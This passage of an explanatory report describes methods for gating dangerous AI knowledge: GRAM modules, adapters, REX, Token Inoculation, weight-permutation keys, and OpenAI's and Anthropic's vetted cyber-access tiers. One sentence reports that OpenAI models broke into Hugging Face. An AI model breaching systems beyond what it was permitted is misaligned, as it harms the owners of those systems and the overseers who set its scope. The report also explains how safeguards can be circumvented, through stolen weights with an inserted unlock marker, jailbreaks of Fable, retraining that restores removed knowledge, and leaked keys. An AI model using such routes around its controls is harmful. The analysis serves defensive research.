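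Moonshot seems to have had a different purpose. According to Maier, the company didn't want open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability, and it noted that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Under this approach, everyone, including defenders, can get the 81% model without vetting. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

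A security company or a criminal group could now try to train the missing material back in. Text about software flaws is plentiful, so the main obstacle would be the hardware needed to retrain a model of this size. They may not think it worth the trouble, since Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7% of the same tasks.

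## Removable modules and hidden switches within one model

The branching recipe can require another full-sized model for each restricted subject. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, mostly from AE Studio with two researchers at Anthropic, published a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate part of a single model. A developer leaves those parts out when it serves the public and switches on the virology part for a vetted virologist.

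### How GRAM sorts knowledge into modules

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the numbers that represent the text. GRAM keeps this network as the "core" and puts several smaller MLPs beside it, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of whatever its active networks produce:

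h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the i-th network, and mᵢ is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The core is E₁, and its switch is always 1. Suppose the four modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The company sets the switches to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for an unvetted user and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for a vetted virologist. The server sets the switches and a user's prompt affects only h_in, so a jailbreak can't turn on a module. The company can also delete the modules from a copy of the model.

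Extra modules would be useless if knowledge of viruses spread through the whole network, as it normally does. GRAM limits this with a technique called gradient routing. After each batch of training text, the training program calculates how every weight should change to improve the predictions. These changes make up the gradient. Ordinary training applies all of them, but gradient routing applies only some, depending on the subject of the batch:

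- For general text, the core processes the batch and its weights change. In some of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part and changes too.
- For virology text, the core and the virology module process the batch together. The module's weights always change, but the core's change only some of the time.

The developer sets how often a module joins in on general batches and how often the core learns from dangerous ones. In the main experiment on dangerous subjects, these rates were 20% and 50%, respectively. GRAM's core therefore learns something from dangerous text, unlike a filtered model.

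### The compute ratio

To judge the separation, Roland and colleagues needed a score they could compare between virology and Lisp. They began with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a small difference late in training can represent a lot of computing.

The compute ratio converts loss into an amount of training. The team trains an ordinary model on all the text as a baseline and records its loss on each subject along the way. To score another model, they find the step at which the baseline had the same loss, then divide by the number of steps that corresponds to the baseline's final loss. If L(s) is the baseline's loss after s steps, then:

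compute ratio = L⁻¹(the other model's loss) ÷ L⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers after s steps is L(s) = 6 × s^(−0.1). Its final loss is about 2.39. Another model has a loss of 2.50 on the same papers. The baseline reached 2.50 at step (6 ÷ 2.50)¹⁰, or about 6,340, so the other model's compute ratio is 0.63. Its loss is only about 5% higher than the baseline's final loss, but it predicts virology papers about as well as the baseline did with 37% less training.

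An ideal system would score at least 1 on the subjects a user is allowed and 0 on the rest. In these experiments, even models trained on filtered data score well above 0 on the removed subjects, because a model trained on English and general science can predict much of a virology paper. The useful baseline for a removed subject is therefore the score of a model that never trained on it.

### From children's stories to virology

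The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, stood in for dangerous subjects. A single GRAM model with about 26 million weights had to match five models trained on filtered data. One of the five was trained without any of the four topics, and the others were each trained with only one of them.

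The team also tried two methods that need less compute. One adds low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained after the rest of the model is finished. The other, called MaxEnt, is a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on forbidden text. The table gives the compute ratios, and its last column shows how much of the removed knowledge each model regained after the team briefly retrained it on those topics.

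| Method | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering in every column. Unlearning removes less to begin with, and retraining brings almost all of it back. The effect also shows in the stories. Given an opening in which a character called Samuel hears a whirring sound before dawn, the GRAM model continued with a small, glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with shiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

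On the same stories, the results depended heavily on the two settings. When the core learned from none of the restricted batches, the model scored 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it learned from all of them, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model wrote better but the separation was much weaker. Whether modules took part in the general batches also mattered. If they never did, the core did well alone (0.98) but worse with a module attached (0.87). If a module always took part, the core came to depend on it, and its score without one fell to 0.79.

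The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. Its general training text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects had about 40 million tokens each: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and reports, and programs in Lisp. Lisp isn't dangerous, but it was included because it is rare enough to stand in for a company's private code.

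GRAM's results were again close to filtering's on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. It used a fifth of the computing because it took one training run instead of five. It also needs less storage, since the GRAM model has about 1 billion weights, including all four modules, while the five filtered models have about 4 billion in total.

The modules also worked together. The model scored about as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and five would cover the 32 that Wybitul thought made separate models impractical. A company could also run a module at partial strength. As the team raised the virology module's weight from 0 to 1, the virology score climbed steadily to about 0.98, while the score on general text stayed the same. A developer might use this to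 give a student less access than a specialist, but nobody has shown that a module at partial strength withholds the dangerous parts of a subject.

Roland and colleagues used a mild retraining test, with about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their simulated attack on filtered models. Roland's team acknowledges that the test represents a limited attacker, and that more text or computing would probably recover some of the knowledge, as it can with filtered models.

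They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, both GRAM and filtering left a wider gap in performance between kept and removed subjects. Their explanation is that a small model improves on virology mainly by learning general English, while a larger one learns more virology itself, which it can't do without the virology papers. The trend is encouraging because a method that worked only on small models would be of little use.

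The evidence is weaker for the largest models because the team trained with each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on kept virology was higher than expected, which the team attributes to a change in how it combined updates from small batches. Larger models also recovered less when retrained, but the retraining sample stayed the same size while the original training text grew, and that alone would explain some of the trend.

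The removal was also partial in absolute terms. In a separate test at 200 million weights, GRAM scored about 0.69 on removed subjects. Rathi and Radford's document filter lowered their largest model's score on a similar measure to about 1/30, but they removed medicine in general. Roland and colleagues set aside particular collections of research papers and apparently left ordinary web pages about viruses in the general text. A company that wanted to keep a subject out of a public model would have to sort the web pages as well.

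### When half the labels are missing

Any classifier will miss some of the dangerous text, and gradient routing may handle these mistakes better than filtering does.

Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 400 million weights by hiding the subject labels on half of the training text. The filter and the adapters had to treat unlabeled text as general, while GRAM used and updated its core and every module on that text. GRAM then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. It did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99.

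The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Training on labeled papers makes the module good at virology, so it also responds strongly to unlabeled virology papers and takes up much of what the model learns from them. Deleting the module then removes that knowledge too.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) examined absorption more closely in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove the Spanish afterward. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the model, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, these models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than hazardous virology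 is from ordinary virology.

Their second test, on Wikipedia, was closer to real conditions. They isolated biology in one part of a 254-million-weight model, deleted that part and then retrained the model on biology articles. It needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, the same as a strictly filtered model, while a model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million. The method made general training about 6% slower.

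For companies with imperfect classifiers, this is probably the strongest argument for modules over filtering. Companies still have to decide what counts as dangerous, because the labeled examples determine what a module collects.

### Adapters as a simpler alternative

Low-rank adapters did nearly as well as GRAM when all the labels were present. An adapter leaves a model's large tables of weights unchanged and adds a correction to each, made by multiplying two thin tables. In the 800-million-weight model, a typical MLP table has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, or about 10.2 million. An adapter with a rank of 128 needs only 128 × (6,400 + 1,600) entries, or about 1 million.

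To use adapters for access control, Roland and colleagues first trained a model on only general text and froze it. They then trained one adapter for each restricted subject, using a mix of text on that subject and general text. This is much like the branching recipe, but the second branch is a small attachment instead of another full model. A server can hold one copy of the main model and attach the virology adapter only for users who have passed the check.

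In another experiment, the team built GRAM's modules in the shape of adapters, and adapters in the shape of GRAM's modules. The shape made little difference. Timing mattered more: the dangerous text could run through the whole of training, as in GRAM, or come at the end. But timing still mattered less than one might expect, since the two methods scored about the same on the main experiment's subjects. This is encouraging for the branching recipe, which depends on late training. Shilov and colleagues cite other work suggesting that a model may learn a subject less well from later fine-tuning than from pretraining, so it is still unclear whether late training would work as well with larger bodies of text.

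Adapters did worse when the team switched several on at once. They also have limited room for new knowledge, so 40 million tokens per subject may have suited them unusually well. But a company can train an adapter for a new subject without repeating pretraining, provided it kept that subject out of the main model. With GRAM, it has to choose the subjects before pretraining starts. For a company with one or two restricted subjects and good labels, adapters seem more practical. GRAM works better when labels are poor or users need several subjects together.

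### What GRAM has not shown

The hardest problem is still that protective and dangerous knowledge overlap. Roland and colleagues write that where abilities are this entangled, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. GRAM makes it easier to give a vetted vaccine researcher her answer, but it doesn't reduce how much protective knowledge the public loses.

Nobody has tried GRAM on a leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in these tests. Roland and colleagues also warn that the method would considerably complicate a company's training system. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and, on whether GRAM will be used in its products, says "we're not sure it ever will be". There is some interest in using it for open-weight models, where the developer would delete the modules before release. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum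 edition*, sent about three weeks after the paper, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed to the research as a promising approach.

These tests, like Rathi and Radford's retraining experiment, measured loss rather than how well a model does a specialist's work. Loss usually predicts performance fairly well, but a low compute ratio doesn't prove that a public model is safe.

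The team also doesn't know how post-training would affect the separation, which matters for the price. If post-training costs half as much as pretraining, as assumed earlier, a GRAM model that needed only one round of it would cost about 1.5C in total, compared with 2.09C for branching into two versions. But post-training changes weights throughout the model, and it could easily move knowledge out of a module or make the core rely on that module.

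### Adding modules to a finished model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence on post-training. It describes REX, a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that, unlike GRAM, can start with a model that has already finished pretraining. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

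In each layer, REX copies the eight experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while the original experts train on ordinary text without the copies. The original experts gradually lose some of their hazardous knowledge, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, the developer removes the copies and applies a light round of unlearning to the remaining model.

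Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, fell from 83.2% to 32.4% on the WMDP biology questions. Putting the copies back raised its score to 80.8%, so a vetted user would regain almost all of the lost performance. The public version's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models tested, most of the loss in general knowledge was in biology and health, where defenders would notice it.

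Jin and colleagues then post-trained the model with the copies attached and removed the copies afterward. The public version's biology score rose to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with unlearning alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in the same training. The separation can therefore survive post-training reasonably well. However, the training text left out the life sciences, and the score of another model in the study, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

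Their control experiments are less reassuring about open-weight release. Removing the copies without the unlearning step left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, so much of the drop came from unlearning, which is easy to reverse. When the team fine-tuned the public version without its copies, as anyone who downloaded it would have to, its score rose from 42.8% to 63.0%, which is still better than unlearning alone. Moving knowledge after pretraining seems to work less cleanly than keeping it separate from the start.

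### Token Inoculation

Lee and colleagues instead leave the hazardous knowledge in place. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains a model to refuse dangerous questions unless its reply begins with a special token. The company adds this token to the model's vocabulary, and only the company's server should be able to insert it.

Training has two stages. In the first, the team continues pretraining on 5,000 documents about hazardous biology, along with general articles, and puts the marker before each sentence that looks hazardous. A scoring program compares each sentence with two groups of sentences, one full of laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR" and the other full of clinical terms such as "patient" and "mortality". Sentences much closer to the laboratory group get the marker. In the main experiment, about 40% of sentences got it.

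The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker, each followed by the answer, and 500 of the same questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal. It also includes about 7,000 ordinary examples so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The marker then determines whether the model answers a hazardous question or refuses it.

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of serving Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The table gives its results on the WMDP biology questions and on an ordinary virology exam.

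| How the model is served | Hazardous biology: correct | Hazardous biology: refused | Ordinary virology: correct | Ordinary virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 79.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Server inserts the marker | 80.4% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| No marker | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| User types the marker into the question | 8.2% | 88.8% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
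| User types it, and the system splits it into ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% | 15.7% | 77.7% |

A vetted user whose requests get the marker loses nothing on either test. A member of the public who has heard about the marker and types it gets more refusals than before, probably because the model learned to respond to it only when it comes immediately before an answer. But the public version also refuses a quarter of the ordinary virology questions, so students and unregistered researchers still lose some useful answers.

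That loss is smaller than with ordinary refusal training. In a separate multiple-choice comparison, ordinary refusal training cut the model's average on biology, virology and nonscientific subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%, while Token Inoculation cut it only to 74.2%. Lee and colleagues also found support for their view that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the dangerous material. They varied the share of the 2,000 marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 training runs of one model.

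With the marker, the model is permissive but not unfiltered. The method's protection depends entirely on who controls the input, because the model cannot check whether a company's server or a stranger wrote the marker. A service that lets customers write the opening words of a reply would first have to remove the marker from that text, and a mistake there would unlock the model for everyone. An ordinary jailbreak could also get around the refusals without the marker.

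Anyone who steals the weights also controls the input. They could insert the marker before each reply and restore the full 80.4% without retraining the model or collecting virology text. Lee and colleagues say that their method assumes the weights stay private and that an open-weight release would need other defenses. A thief who stole GRAM's core without its modules would gain much less, but one who also took the modules would have the complete model.

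### Switches that use the weights themselves

Other researchers have tried putting the switch in the weights instead of the text. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted a model of 1.7 billion weights so that a server can turn down its capacity at 84 places, with ten levels at each. Each user gets a particular combination of settings. When the team combined the restrictions for two subjects, both subjects generally stayed suppressed, but settings that did little harm separately could together damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A company would therefore have to test the combinations it planned to offer. The protection also assumes that users can only send requests and never get the weights.

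In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) want a switch that still works after the developer has published everything. They explain that a password in the prompt is too weak because, when earlier researchers locked abilities behind one, training on a small number of examples restored the abilities without it. Withholding an adapter would be safer, but then part of the model would no longer be open.

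One method uses a secret key to rearrange about 5% of the weights. In the published order, the weights form an ordinary public model. A vetted user applies the key, which swaps certain parts between layers, and gets a model with additional abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, which can add as little as 5% to the cost of pretraining. In one test, a model of 180 million weights learned 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. In another, a model of 650 million weights learned Spanish only in its keyed arrangement.

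The team found that the lock resisted fine-tuning and attackers who had part of the key, but they tested it on harmless stand-ins because models this small can't show dangerous abilities. Every vetted user who runs the model on their own machines also has to keep the key secret. If one of them leaks the key, it will unlock every copy already downloaded, and the developer can't change the lock on those copies.

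## Cybersecurity programs: one model with two levels of safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run trusted access programs for cybersecurity, which work mainly by loosening the safeguards on models restricted to approved users. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that Google's Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. Google had previously emphasized a small, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs have several levels of access.

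### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work on its own for hours or days. The company had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and ran classifiers to spot suspicious activity. Both safeguards could hinder legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which might come from someone who wants to fix the program or someone who wants to attack it.

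Individuals who proved their identity ran into fewer of these blocks. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, they submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Even vetted users weren't allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

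In April OpenAI added higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Some partners had complained that earlier models refused questions with both defensive and offensive uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the program, but at first only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could get the new model. OpenAI also gave it to government AI institutes in the US and Britain so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

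GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The user asks for an exploit, which is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw:

- The public GPT-5.5 triggers a warning or offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions.
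- GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks it to attack a live web address, it declines.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking the live address and tries it out on a test server.

Nothing in the last request shows who owns the address, so at the most permissive level OpenAI depends on having vetted the right people and monitoring what they do. At the middle level, safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or keeping access to it.

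A company that applies must describe its security work and what it wants the model for. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and a purchase doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. This discretion fits awkwardly with OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which argued against centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves" and in favor of objective checks. Under the mid-2026 rules, approved companies could use the model only for internal work and couldn't resell access or build it into a product.

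In August, OpenAI reorganized the vetted levels into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorized attacks. It also announced that individuals would have to protect their accounts with hardware security keys starting September 1. The table shows which model each level provided.

| Level | May 2026 | August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
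| Defensive work (Blue) | GPT-5.5 with looser classifiers | GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, in early testing |
| Authorized attacks (Red) | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers first |

The program now also subsidizes cyber defense. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defenders in February and now offers $1 billion, according to its *Daybreak* page.

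### What "cyber-permissive" training changes

OpenAI describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 that it fine-tuned to be "cyber-permissive". The fine-tuning, presumably on examples of the model helping with security requests, changes when the model refuses. It produces a second set of weights, but these differ far less from the original weights than those of a separately pretrained model would.

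Switching off the classifiers for vetted users without changing the model, as Daybreak Blue does, may be enough for everyday defensive work, but it achieves little on harder requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

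Nearly all the refusals in that test therefore came from the model's training. A developer that wants to serve penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, has to retrain the model as well as change its settings. The test measured only whether the model was willing to answer, not how good its answers were.

Training a model to be more permissive doesn't necessarily make it more skilled. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it didn't expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in finding unknown flaws and developing exploits, but its results were mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also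 did best on a harder exploitation test under the standard limit on the number of steps.

The difference in skill has grown with GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026), it is a version of GPT-6 Astra. Shao reports that it outperforms the general-purpose Astra on most security tasks. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI raised its rating of the cyber model's hacking ability from High to Critical.

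This makes GPT-6 Cyber a little more than a permissive model, since its weights probably hold some skills that Astra's don't. But Astra, the public model, also has most of the dangerous ability behind its safeguards, so it is not a filtered model. OpenAI had delayed Astra's release in August because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

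Loosening safeguards also creates a risk even when users are honest, because a model that works for hours on its own might attack something its user never meant it to touch. OpenAI models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face earlier in the year. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* launch page therefore puts much of its emphasis on training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also advises customers to run such models in environments isolated from sensitive systems and the open internet.

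### From Project Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In early April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations so they could look for flaws in their own software. It did not release the model publicly because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws.

On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such capabilities, but said that a general release would require strong and precise safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge,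 any other developer had yet built.

A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable's safeguards were broad rather than precise, blocking dual-use security work in general and sending the riskier requests to an older, weaker model. A US export order temporarily suspended access to both models, but Anthropic has kept the pairing through versions 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

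Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 states that Fable and Mythos share "identical model weights" and explains how Fable handles a security request:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers inside the model as it works, screens all traffic and flags anything that seems related to hacking.
2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversation. Its judgment and the probe's together determine whether to block the request.
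3. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place.

The user may still get a useful answer, but from a model that can do less harm. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened in all of its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

The same model can do far more without those safeguards. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and asked for working exploits. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98.0%), compared with 52.4% for Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. Only the safeguards keep Fable users from this ability. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so the exploits wouldn't necessarily work against the real browser.

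Because the restrictions are outside the model's weights, Anthropic can change them between versions. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders generally have the source code for the software they protect, while attackers often don't.

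The rule is sensible but imperfect, since someone who finds suspected malware on a hospital server has only the compiled program to examine. OpenAI seems to have made a similar distinction, because it presented analyzing compiled software as a new ability of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was available only to vetted users.

Anthropic has also tried to reduce needless blocking. Fable 5.1 interrupted far fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did at launch, though more than Opus 5 did. Outside security, the safeguards now seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

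### The Cyber Verification Program

Security workers who need more than Fable allows can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program once had one level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers, and each also includes Mythos 5.1 and later versions. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide.

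| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organizations | 25 |

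An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it protects its accounts properly. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks on its staff and show that it does this kind of work, for example with professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

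The company aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has made the two-week target hard to meet. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets access to that tier while the review continues.

No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass data destruction, physical damage and election interference, as well as any request that states a malicious purpose. The program also keeps the biology safeguards, and life scientists have to apply to a separate program.

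Like OpenAI, Anthropic limits approved organizations to internal work by default, but it allows some exceptions for security firms that serve clients. A firm can apply to use the model and give its clients finished work that its staff have reviewed. The clients never write prompts or see the model's raw output.

Anthropic applies the same principle in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to approve. Its scans have run on a Mythos model since August, though most customers have no direct access to one. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only a specific result, such as a patch. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar arrangement, in which organizations benefit from a powerful system they can't operate themselves. This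 arrangement seems the most promising way to reach a small hospital or water company, which may have nobody qualified to pass a vetting check or use Mythos well.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the program's first two months, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the reports, disclosing the flaws and fixing them. OpenAI says that by April its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 high or critical flaws. Codex Security is a separate product, so this isn't evidence for the more permissive models.

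OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and get past one of the engine's protective barriers. Google then fixed the problem.

With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's developer, soon began releasing fixes. The model also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same research setup. Each of these exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

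OpenAI's own staff did most of this work, so it is better evidence of what the models can do than of the value of giving outsiders access to them. In a testimonial OpenAI chose for its announcement, the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. Glasswing's total is stronger evidence for outside access because it comes from outside organizations, but it doesn't show how many of the same flaws a public model would have found.

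Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Axios reported in April that some security experts doubted whether many of the flaws AI tools found were new or easy to exploit.

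Anthropic's later tests fit Epoch AI's conclusion. When the company had its models search open-source programs for flaws with no hint of where to look, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 turned a flaw into full control over what the program did next on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

The restricted model's advantage may therefore lie mostly in exploitation, a skill that defenders need as well as attackers. A team with thousands of reported flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is serious. For example, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought. If sorting and repair are now the bottleneck, such proof may help defenders more than another thousand reports would.

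### Vetted and still refused

Passing the check hasn't always ended the refusals. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models as companies tried to help them without helping attackers. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, then OpenAI's most permissive model. OpenAI's own test supported these complaints, as the model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests.

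GPT-5.6-Cyber largely solved this problem for people with Daybreak Red access. Those with Blue access had also passed a check, but the model would still have refused 98% of the same requests from them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since OpenAI intends Blue for defensive work, but it means that a defender who occasionally needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable has to qualify as a professional attacker. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may encounter some refusals and blocks on work their tier allows while it refines its safeguards.

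### Compared with a filtered public model

Giving one model two levels of safeguards is much cheaper than training two models with different levels of knowledge. Under the earlier assumptions for the branching recipe, a second model adds 0.59 times the cost of a pretraining run. Anthropic's pairing needs only classifiers, not a second model, and OpenAI's needs some extra fine-tuning. A company can also correct its mistakes quickly, as Anthropic did by letting everyone search source code for flaws.

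Filtering might not achieve much in cybersecurity. Moonshot's late attempt removed only about a sixth of the hacking ability that its new training had added, because so much of the rest came from general programming skill. Fable's rerouting limits the public to an older model's ability on hacking tasks and leaves its programming ability mostly intact. Because cybersecurity overlaps so much with ordinary work, safeguards are probably a better choice than filtering for a hosted model, at least while they work.

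Because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, a successful jailbreak of Fable could give the user all of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic's testing suggests that getting past Fable 5.1's safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. The company also can't publish Fable's weights without publishing Mythos's, and anyone who stole the weights of one would have both.

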